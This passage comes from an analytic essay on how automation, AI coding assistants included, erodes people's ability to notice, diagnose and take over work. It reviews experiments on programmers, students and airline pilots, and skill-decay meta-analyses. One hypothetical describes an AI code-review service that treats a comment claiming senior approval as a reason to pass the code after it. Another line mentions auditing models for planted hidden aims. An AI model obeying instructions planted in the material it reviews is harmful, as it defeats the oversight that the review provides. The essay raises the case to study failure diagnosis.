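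Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All could search the web, and 26 also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code, and debugging, which here meant identifying and explaining errors.

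The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group 67%, according to Anthropic. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, not 17%, but the conclusion does not depend on this.) The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). If the scores follow normal curves, a randomly chosen unaided programmer would beat a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

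The programmers who used AI gained little from it. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although all of them completed the second task and four of the unaided programmers did not.

#### Why debugging suffered most

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to AI users running into fewer errors as they worked. The median AI user ran into one error, and the median programmer without AI ran into three. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without any errors, only two worked without AI.

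Many errors were misspelled names, and fixing those teaches little. Fixing others requires some understanding of Trio. For example, Python gives a warning when a program prepares an operation that should run in the background but never waits for it to run. To fix this, the programmer has to learn how Trio starts and finishes such operations. The unaided group met far more errors of this kind, and the quiz tested the ideas needed to fix them.

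This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because it did not control how many errors each person encountered. Some further evidence comes from how the AI users worked. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
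| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who kept asking the AI to debug or check their code scored lowest. They were also the slowest, so a lack of time on the task doesn't explain their scores. They relied on the assistant to find the causes of their errors. The seven people who asked only about concepts also met many errors, but they worked out the causes themselves and scored 65%. Meeting errors therefore doesn't seem to be enough to score well.

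Fixing errors doesn't seem to be the only way to learn, either. The two people with the highest average let the AI write their code and then asked it questions about the code. Two people can't establish much, but it adds some support that people who copied the AI's code out by hand did not do noticeably better than those who pasted it. The better groups all thought about why the code worked.

The twelve people in the table's top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%. So the whole loss came from half of the AI users. But the participants chose their own way of working, and a more curious or more capable programmer may ask more questions and also score higher on any quiz. The results therefore don't show that anybody can avoid the loss by asking better questions, and Anthropic makes no causal claim about the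 patterns.

#### How far the result goes

Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so the especially large gap in debugging is tentative and should be tested again. The overall gap is better supported, because they had preregistered that outcome and an earlier pilot with 20 people found an even larger gap (d = 1.7).

The participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks, and the whole session lasted about an hour. They didn't need Trio for their jobs, and might have learned more if they had expected to be woken at night when the program failed. The quiz also had no questions on writing code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want small syntax errors to affect the scores. The results therefore concern diagnosing and give little evidence of whether the AI users could have done the work by hand.

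A more basic limit is that nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so it is evidence that people failed to learn a skill, not that they lost one. It doesn't show whether a programmer who spent ten years debugging before she got an AI assistant would lose her ability quickly or keep it for a long time.

### From assistants to coding agents

Shen and Tamkin's participants had to ask for help and then put the answer into their program. Many programmers now use coding agents, which edit the files directly, and Shen and Tamkin expected these to harm learning more.

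In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code. The other used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only a few lines of generic syntax at a time, so these students had to write or adapt the program themselves. The students did not know they would later be asked about their code.

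People who used the agent built a more accurate page in less time, but understood it much less well (d above 0.8). Those who checked the agent's edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but still scored below the chatbot group's average.

Students had to identify elements in their code, choose which of two equivalent snippets was theirs, say what a snippet was for, and predict how the page would behave if the code were changed. Agent users did worse on every kind of question except prediction, which is the closest of the four to diagnosing a fault. Each student answered at most three prediction questions, so the study could have missed a real difference. Still, the large overall gap mostly shows that agent users didn't know what was in their program or why it was there, and an engineer can look some of that up.

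Balepur and colleagues also asked the students to add features to their page using only the limited chatbot. Agent users did slightly better, because they started from better code. When the researchers compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, agent users did worse. This second result is hard to interpret because the agent made most first versions accurate. Matching on accuracy therefore compares agent users who did unusually badly with chatbot users who did unusually well, and these may be quite different students. The task also didn't directly test whether students could find a fault.

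*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested something closer to a real takeover. The 78 participants knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they were to use. Some coded by hand and some with unrestricted AI. The rest also used AI, but they had to explain how generated code worked before it could go into their program, and a second AI model judged the explanation. Everyone then had 30 minutes to work without AI on maintaining a program.

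Of the people with unrestricted AI, 77% failed this maintenance task, compared with 39% of those who had been made to explain the code. The two groups had done equally well at building the program. The researcher decided who had to explain the code, so more curious participants could not choose the better group themselves, as they could in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The result supports the idea that people keep more understanding when they reason about AI's output. It doesn't show how much understanding they lose compared with coding by hand, because both groups used AI.

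### Giving up sooner

Finding a fault usually takes several attempts. Starr and Storey describe a set of recordings in which professional developers edited and ran their code seven times on average before they fixed a defect. Someone who knows enough to find the cause may still miss it if she stops after the second attempt.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes people give up sooner. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already held the solution to every problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did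 not depend on their answers.

| Last three problems | Solved: had AI before | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI before | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone without AI beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

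Skipping accounts for at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even assuming people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers. Adults don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so this can't be ordinary skill decay. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. A simpler possibility is that the other group was warmed up, having just worked through eleven or twelve problems by themselves.

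In the improved experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. As with Shen and Tamkin's patterns, people chose how to use the assistant, so their use of it may not explain the difference, although these groups had performed similarly on the problems beforehand.

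Nobody in these experiments had to find a fault, and Liu and colleagues tested people only right after taking the AI away. If the effect wears off by the next morning, it matters mainly to people who lose the AI in the middle of a job, though that is the usual situation in a takeover.

### When people learn more with AI

Other experiments have found the opposite effect on learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

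One reason may be that all the students had the same amount of time, and those with AI did not finish early. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Most ChatGPT users treated it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the work for them. Their essays were better on the day, but this 9% had no such advantage when they wrote another essay a week later without AI.

The tests covered facts and concepts, and the students had no faults to find. An AI tutor can explain gene editing well without giving students practice at working out why an experiment failed. This difference doesn't fully explain why the results conflict, since Shen and Tamkin's AI users also did worse on questions about concepts. But their participants were told to finish as fast as they could, which would encourage them to ask the AI for the answer.

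Evidence from schools and universities is similar. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students on a commercial mathematics platform, links generative AI to less study time and less knowledge. It also describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted GPT-4 raised students' practice results by 48%, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), by contrast, teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and in a trial with 7,200 students the tools improved results in supervised exams. AI tools can evidently help people learn if someone designs them for that purpose, but few companies choose a coding agent based on how much it helps people learn.

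Neither of the longer studies of working programmers tested whether they could still diagnose a fault without AI. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users write substantially more code and also delete much more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and asked how they perceived their work. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less about diagnosing if an AI does the work while they are learning, but hardly any about how fast experienced programmers lose that ability. Research on pilots is a partial substitute, because *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they could still recognise faulty instruments.

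### Why rehearsing known faults may not be enough

If people learn to diagnose by finding faults, an obvious remedy is to give them faults to practise on. Airlines have done this for decades, but the regular checks that pilots must pass use standardised scenarios, so pilots can often predict what will go wrong.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release, describes an experiment on whether this training works. Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, ran the experiment, published in 2013, with the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies from their training, including a stall. The pilots faced each emergency both as it was presented in training and when they had no reason to expect it.

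The pilots dealt with the familiar versions in much the same way, and mostly correctly. When the emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were slower and varied much more. Since these were the same emergencies, the pilots evidently knew what to do once they recognised the situation. In a scheduled check, a pilot knows that something will happen and can guess what from a short list, so he practises the response but doesn't have to do most of the diagnosis.

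We can't attribute all of the difference to diagnosis, because a surprised pilot may also notice the problem later or be too startled to think clearly for a few seconds. In any of these cases, a good result in a scheduled drill overstates how well the pilot would handle an unexpected problem on an ordinary flight.

Casner and his colleagues surprised pilots with faults the pilots had met before. Faults that nobody has met are harder still, and Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce them, because the people who program it don't know about them either. She cited work by Duncan showing that training people to recognise faults doesn't teach them to deal with unknown ones. Written procedures don't cover unknown faults either, so plants expect operators to fill in what the procedures leave out. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them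 in the system "to provide intelligence".

Suppose the software company drills its engineers on three ways the review service can fail: somebody lowers the text limit, somebody deletes a rule, or the vendor changes the model. Engineers get quick at checking all three. Then a programmer leaves a comment in the code saying that a senior colleague has already approved this part, and the service treats the comment as a reason to pass whatever follows it. An engineer who has only learned the list checks her three causes, finds nothing and is stuck. One who knows that the service reads comments along with the code has a chance of thinking of a fourth. (Researchers who practise auditing AI models on hidden aims that colleagues have planted face a similar difficulty with aims that nobody planted.)

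Bainbridge recommended training people in general strategies instead of specific responses. Nobody can teach the unknown properties of a system, but trainees can practise solving problems with the information they have, and trainers can give them faults they haven't seen before. This advice is sensible, but the experiment with the pilots doesn't test it because every fault in it was familiar.

Drilling people on a short list of faults can also do harm. Suppose that on the day the comment causes trouble, the engineer also finds that somebody has slightly lowered the text limit. She knows this fault best, so she restores the limit and reports that she has found the cause. But the service still follows instructions in the comments about what to approve.

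## How well does the ability to do the work by hand survive?

If the engineer finds the misleading comment and withdraws the review service's permission to approve changes, people will have to read the forty changes that are waiting. Executing can fail in three ways. People may have lost their hand-eye skills, which matter a great deal to a pilot but hardly at all to a reviewer. They may have forgotten the steps of the job or their order. Or the organisation may have too few people to do all the work, even if each of them can still do it.

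### Gain and timing

Bainbridge reports that experienced operators make as few adjustments as possible when they move a process to a new level, and the output gets there smoothly and quickly. Under an inexperienced operator, the output swings back and forth around the target. She thought that an operator who only watches an automated process may become inexperienced again, especially by losing the refinements of gain (how large a correction to make relative to the error) and timing (when to correct, and how long to wait before correcting again).

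An invented example shows why both matter. A vessel is 10 degrees too cold, and changes to its heating valve take two minutes to affect the temperature. The table shows how many degrees the vessel is below its target temperature. Negative numbers mean it is too hot.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects by the right amount, then waits | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
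| Corrects by half as much again, then waits | 10 | 10 | −5 | −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| Corrects by the right amount every minute | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The second operator overshoots, but each swing is half the size of the last. The third always turns the valve by the right amount for the error he sees, but he doesn't allow for earlier corrections that haven't taken effect yet, so the temperature keeps swinging 10 degrees either side of the target.

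A practised operator knows how the plant will respond, so she can make the whole correction without waiting to see the result. An operator who has lost that knowledge has to make a change, watch, and adjust. If the temperature then swings, he can't easily tell whether the valve is sticking or he has misjudged the correction. If it swung after the practised operator's single correction, she would have good reason to suspect the plant. Losing the ability to execute therefore makes diagnosis harder too. It also adds work, because he has to counteract his own corrections when something is probably wrong with the plant. Bainbridge argued that an operator who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

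The third operator's mistake can also happen in work that takes no physical skill. Suppose a website's automatic scaling fails and an engineer has to add servers herself. New servers take several minutes to start. She adds ten, sees no improvement, adds ten more, and soon has far too many.

### Recent practice and years of experience

Bainbridge cited studies of how experienced and inexperienced operators differ, but none that measured how quickly experienced operators come to perform like inexperienced ones. Airline pilots offer better evidence, because simulators record exactly how they fly.

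Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. They had to follow the instrument landing system's two radio beams toward the runway in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director (the display that shows pilots where to steer). Cloud then hid the runway, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine.

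Pilots' total flying hours were unrelated to any measure of performance, but their recent practice was related to several. In the previous month the pilots had flown between none and ten approaches by hand, with an average of three, and those who had flown more held a steadier airspeed (r = −0.44, after allowing for total hours). Recent practice accounts for about a fifth of the variation in airspeed control that total hours leave unexplained. Ebbatson notes that others have named poor airspeed control as a cause of many accidents involving manual flying. Long experience of less automated aircraft was related only to how pilots moved the controls, not to how accurately they flew.

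The contrast between recent and long-term practice is less sharp than Ebbatson's thesis suggests. He lists twelve significant correlations for recent approaches and six for long-term manual experience, but his p-values imply a one-sided test for recent approaches and a stricter, two-sided test for long-term experience. With a two-sided test for both, only five of the twelve remain significant. He also had more than 70 measures, so about four would be significant by chance alone. The airspeed result is the most reliable because it easily passes the two-sided test (p is about 0.003).

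The correlation doesn't show that practice caused the steadier flying, because pilots who are good at flying by hand may choose to do it more often. But all these pilots had just passed their annual licence check, which probably narrowed the differences between them and may have made the correlation weaker than it would be in an ordinary week.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared short-haul and long-haul pilots, using 126 pilots whom a European airline had picked at random. Schedules largely determine how often these pilots land, so the comparison depended less on their own choices.

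| | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Total flight hours | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

In one study, short-haul and long-haul pilots flew an approach to Munich by hand, in gusty wind and low cloud, after the autopilot and flight director had failed. Whether they flew short-haul or long-haul best predicted how far they strayed from the landing guidance beams, with long-haul pilots straying further. Recent practice was a better predictor than total hours, hours on the type of aircraft, or years since flight school. Neither time since training nor total experience easily explains why short-haul pilots did better, because short-haul captains had left flight school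 six years earlier than long-haul first officers, and short-haul first officers had the fewest hours of any group.

*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) compares how far short-haul and long-haul pilots strayed from the correct path, measured in dots, the units on the cockpit display. The licensing standard allows at most one dot. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots typically strayed 0.12 to 0.15 dots sideways and 0.17 to 0.18 dots vertically, depending on their style of flying. Long-haul pilots, who were less practised, typically strayed 0.24 to 0.28 dots sideways and 0.31 to 0.41 dots vertically. This was about twice as far, but on average still well inside the limit.

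A group's average can be within the one-dot limit even when some of its pilots exceed it. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared the two most different groups, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Seven of the 27 captains broke the limit at some point, as did two of the 30 first officers. This difference alone could be chance (p is about 0.07 in an exact test). The groups differed much more clearly in their average deviations, with effect sizes of r = 0.73 sideways and 0.74 vertically. However, the captains were 20 years older, and their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on executive decisions, while the first officers' had included manual flying practice. The study may also share pilots with the sample of 126, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

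The main weakness of all the comparisons between fleets is that the crews flew different aircraft. Long-haul crews flew the Airbus A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the short-haul crews' A320, less agile, and faster on its final approach. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the extra weight may even help in gusty wind, but the A340 may still be harder to fly precisely. Ebbatson's study doesn't have this problem because all his pilots flew the same type. However, his pilots may have chosen how much to practise, which is less of a concern in the fleet comparisons because the schedule decided it. Together the studies are reasonable evidence that recent practice keeps hand control precise, although none of them assigned pilots to practise more or less.

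#### Did the pilots overcorrect?

If Bainbridge was right about gain and timing, unpractised pilots should also move the controls too much. Long-haul pilots made larger movements than short-haul pilots with the sidestick, the small lever that steers an Airbus. For sideways movements, fleet (long-haul or short-haul) accounted for 28% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, and rank for only 4%. In the last 270 feet, long-haul pilots moved the stick sideways and fore-and-aft at once for about three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds for short-haul pilots. Instructors advise against this on Airbus aircraft because it gives the pilot less clear feedback on what each movement did. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar think that pilots in both fleets partly overcontrolled the aircraft near the ground, making too many small, overlapping corrections.

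But a pilot who is further off the path needs larger corrections. Vertical deviations and fore-and-aft stick movements were correlated (0.39 to 0.71 across the four groups between 1,000 and 270 feet). They would be correlated whether clumsy movements caused the deviations or the deviations called for larger movements. Even with every stick movement recorded, the researchers had much the same trouble as Bainbridge's operator in telling cause from effect. They also say they can't separate the effect of practice on stick movements from that of the aircraft.

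Long-haul pilots also left small deviations uncorrected more often. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar suggest that pilots with little recent practice may do this to save effort, because flying by hand takes more of their attention. If so, some of the lost precision comes from a sensible choice rather than clumsiness.

Pilots seem to know that their manual flying has got worse, but perhaps not by how much. Seventy-seven percent of Ebbatson's pilots said that operating a highly automated aircraft had reduced their manual flying ability. For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline licence. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report that these pilots also rated their own skills more highly than their flying justified.

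#### Losing touch within one session

People can also do badly after automation fails even when they have had no time to forget a skill. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people share a simulated control task with a computer in various ways. Either the person or the computer could monitor the displays, generate options, choose between them or carry out the choice. While the automation worked, automating the last step helped performance most. When it failed, people who had relied on the computer to carry out the choices recovered less well.

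Automating the choice instead lowered people's workload and improved their situation awareness, but raised performance only slightly. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on car routes, in which people who had let an expert system decide were slower when they had to decide for themselves. One explanation that fits both results is that people recover badly when they haven't been doing the part of the work they need to take back. In the route experiment, that part was choosing, while in the control task people also had to act on their choices. For a programmer who tells a coding agent what to build and lets it write everything, that part is writing the code, although a simulated control task is very different from writing software.

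### Steps recalled in order

A clumsy correction usually shows on the instruments soon afterwards, but leaving out a step in a procedure may have no effect for weeks. Suppose the company's reviewers used to check whether a change would alter customer records before they approved it. A reviewer who has forgotten this step will finish sooner, and the review will feel as thorough as before.

*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reviews older research on pilots who stopped flying. They generally kept well-learned motor skills, but within a few months their ability to carry out procedures from memory, mental calculation and spatial awareness had declined significantly. Casner and colleagues describe an experiment by Mengelkoch in which this decline had appeared after four months without flying. They conclude from it that hand-eye skills need only occasional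 practice once people have learned them well, but cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well people have learned them. Their own simulator study of Boeing 747 pilots found a similar pattern.

"Cognitive" here covers both remembering a procedure and reasoning about a situation, so part of this evidence concerns diagnosing. The distinction matters because a written checklist can make up for a forgotten procedure, but it can't restore a pilot's sense of how far and when to move the controls, or explain a fault its writer didn't anticipate.

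Checklists have drawbacks, though. Bainbridge expected people who follow advice to react more slowly and act less smoothly than people who work out the steps themselves. Some failures also leave no time to read. For those, she suggested that people practise responses until they become automatic, which would give them time to think. A code reviewer, however, can nearly always spare a minute to read a list. A forgotten procedure is probably the easiest loss in this section for an office to repair, as long as somebody wrote the procedure down while people still used it and has kept it up to date.

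### The volume of work

A pilot who takes over from the autopilot still has only one aircraft to fly. But office automation often increases the amount of work done, so a firm that goes back to doing the work by hand may face far more of it than its staff ever handled that way.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that gave up its accounting software and discovered that its employees could no longer do the work by hand. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) cites this case and argues that organisations that withdraw an AI system often expect the old abilities to return by themselves, but may be short of skilled staff, have lost knowledge that nobody wrote down, and employ people who no longer trust their own judgement. By then, they have also adapted their workflows and performance targets to the system. This is mainly an argument, and evidence from inside organisations is scarce. For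 example, Frimpong notes that there is no independently verified account of how Amazon's experimental recruiting tool affected its recruiters' work after the company dropped it.

Even a firm whose staff have kept all their skill may be unable to maintain its output without AI. Anthropic says that its AI model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. The company's programmers might be able to produce more than the other 20% by hand, because they now spend some of their time directing Claude and checking its work. If they spend half their time writing code themselves, they could produce 40% of the present amount by writing code all day at the same pace. If they spend only a fifth of their time on it, they could produce the whole amount, which would also mean that Claude had not increased the company's output. The share of code that an AI writes is therefore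 a poor measure of how well people could manage without it.

A comparison of output with an earlier baseline is more useful. He and colleagues (2026) found that developers at one firm were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests each as at baseline. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to review and merge. Suppose that the baseline represents work by hand, and that the average pull request takes as much work as before. The share of present output that the firm could produce by hand is then

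share = s × a / 2.09

where s is how fast developers now work by hand compared with the baseline, and a is the proportion of them who can work by hand at all. The values of s and a below are invented.

| Speed by hand (s) | Developers able to work by hand (a) | Share of present output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 48% |
| 80% | 100% | 38% |
| 100% | 75% | 36% |
| 80% | 75% | 29% |

Even if nobody had lost any skill, the firm could replace only 48% of its output. Training could therefore raise the share from 29% to 48% at most. That maximum falls as output per developer rises, and would be 25% at four times the baseline.

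These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The firm could replace less than the table suggests if developers already had some AI help at the baseline, or more of the important work if developers now submit more trivial changes. Developers may also work slowly at first in code an agent wrote, since they may not know what is in it.

Individual skill can matter a great deal if a firm doesn't need everything it now produces. If only a third of the changes were essential, such as security repairs and work with a legal deadline, the firm could complete those under the first three rows of the table but not the last. A modest loss of skill would then determine whether it could complete them.

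If a firm can't refuse work, the work it doesn't finish piles up. Suppose the software company receives forty changes a day and its reviewers can read thirty. After twenty working days, two hundred changes are waiting. To keep up, every reviewer would have to work a third faster, which is hard for people who are already good at the job. The software company could let some changes wait, but an accounting firm has to close all its clients' books.

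Training new people takes time as well. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate how much spare ability an organisation needs during the delay. In their example, it loses 10% of its ability to check work in each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. It must therefore start with 1.372 times the ability it needs, because 1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1. An organisation that needs ten capable reviewers would have to start with nearly fourteen.

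The 10% is an assumption, and people who suddenly review code all day may regain skill instead of losing it, or they may resign. Some regulators require pilots and reactor operators to have recent practice, but such rules protect each person's skill without ensuring that there are enough people. Gan and Gan observe that keeping people in practice means giving up some of AI's speed, volume and cost advantages every day, so an employer has a constant reason not to do it. At the assumed rate of loss, a company that had cut its team to exactly ten because the review service was doing so well would be short of reviewers within a month.

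## Which of the three erodes fastest?

Gan and Gan's example assumes that an organisation loses a tenth of its ability to check work each period. A real organisation would need a measured rate, and probably separate rates for noticing, diagnosing and executing. The usual summary in aviation is that pilots keep their manual control skills for years but lose their mental skills within months. The evidence supports part of this, but the summary doesn't rank the three abilities, because holding the aircraft steady and remembering the next step of a procedure are both part of executing.

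### Four months without flying

The summary goes back to *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills* (Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, 1971). The researchers taught two groups to fly a simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other. After four months without flying, people had forgotten enough of the procedures (sequences of separate actions) to matter in practice. Their continuous control of the aircraft was measurably worse in only some respects, and never by enough to matter.

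Casner and colleagues say that US rules on recent experience reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly without passengers in weather clear enough to see outside. Flying on instruments demands more thought, and the limit for it is six months.

According to Casner and colleagues, the 1971 experiment also showed that people lose the ability to picture the aircraft's position, calculate in their heads and recognise abnormal situations. But its main result compares remembering sequences of actions with controlling the aircraft, which are both parts of executing. It is good evidence that people forget the steps first, but weak evidence about diagnosing.

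### Rates of loss across many skills

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, should show whether the pattern holds outside flying. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) draws on 53 articles, mostly about laboratory tasks. It measures each loss in standard deviations, so a loss of 1 means the average person after the break did worse than about 84% of people had done straight after training.

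*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the calculation on studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve physical movement. The table gives its accuracy results, with the number of experimental results behind each figure in brackets.

| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Skills involving movement, accuracy only (Tatel) |
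|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | +0.02 (3) | Included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The figures for all skills do not rise steadily with the length of the break. People seem to have lost more after two weeks than after two months. Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the break and later performance across the eight intervals, but this depends almost entirely on the shortest interval, which has only three results from 45 people. Without it, the correlation is −0.07. Each interval also combines different tasks and different people, so an interval with many easily remembered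 tasks will make forgetting look slow. The figures show that people lose skills they don't use, but they are a poor guide to how fast they lose them.

The comparison between physical and cognitive tasks is more useful here. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which is the best general support for the idea that physical skills last longer than mental ones. But the losses on cognitive tasks varied a great deal (with a standard deviation of 0.83 after allowing for chance), so people must have retained many mental skills better than many physical ones.

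Other comparisons in the same meta-analysis are harder to fit with the summary. People lost less skill on tasks with a fixed sequence, such as preflight checks, than on continuous tasks (0.71 against 1.04). This is the opposite of what happened to the procedures in 1971, and of what Arthur and colleagues had expected. The reason may be that they classed problem solving as a continuous task along with tracking, so the category mixes reasoning with hand control. The choice of measure mattered even more than the kind of task. Losses averaged 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.32 when they scored speed, so the measure they chose could determine whether physical or mental skills appeared to erode faster.

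Tatel's results are also mixed. Skills involving movement hardly declined in the first week, whereas the full range of skills in the earlier meta-analysis declined by a whole standard deviation. That fits the idea that factual knowledge goes first. After more than a year, however, skills involving movement had declined about twice as much as the full range, so they did not last in these studies. Both figures for that interval are based on very few results.

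Tatel and Ackerman (2025) later published a much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, covering 1,344 results from 457 reports. They treated time as continuous instead of sorting it into intervals, and found that losses grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People had lost half their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

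These are the best available rates for executing, but they cover only skills that involve movement, so they don't compare physical skills with purely mental ones. Many of the newer studies come from health care, where a task such as inserting a breathing tube takes both a steady hand and a memory for the steps. The rates describe the combined loss of dexterity and memory.

They also may not apply to someone with a long career behind her. Airline pilots have practised for thousands of hours, and people generally retain a skill better if they keep practising after they can already do it. Even so, extra practice may not protect a skill indefinitely. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a two-dimensional tracking task for either one hour or eight. More practice made them better at it, but after two years without practice the two groups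 performed alike. (Eight hours is still very little next to a pilot's career.)

Published retention rates may also overstate how much skill people would have in a takeover, where the first attempt matters most. If a test involves many attempts, people relearn the skill while they take it, and their average score hides how much they had lost (*Procedural skill retention and decay*). *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that weaknesses in design, measurement and analysis still prevent a definitive answer about how much skill people keep.

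### Does using the automation count as practice?

The people in these experiments stopped practising, but people who work with automation still do the rest of the job, which might help them remember how to do the part they leave to a machine. Volz tested this for flight planning in *Cognitive skill degradation*, and published the work with her supervisor, Michael Dorneich, in 2020. Students who had never planned a flight learned to work out headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule, and trained until they got every practice question right. They then took five tests, two weeks apart. They all used the slide rule in the first and last tests, but some used an app that did the calculations in the three tests in between.

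| Group | First test | Last test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule every time (18 students) | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Alternated between slide rule and app (12) | 83% | 47% | 36 points |
| App in the three middle tests (16) | 77% | 37% | 40 points |

The app users' scores fell twice as far as those of the students who kept using the slide rule (p = 0.045). No other two groups differed significantly on this measure. The app users also found the last test harder work than the first, while the slide rule group did not. Using the app evidently didn't maintain the skill as well as doing the calculations by hand. But every student took a test every two weeks, so we can't compare the app users with people who did no flight planning for eight weeks. The app may have done harm only by replacing practice.

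These students had also barely learned the skill. The slide rule group's scores dropped between the first and second tests, after two weeks, and then stayed level. None of the students found out which answers they had got wrong, so practice couldn't correct their mistakes. The experiment shows how quickly beginners lose a newly learned method. An experienced planner would probably lose the skill more slowly.

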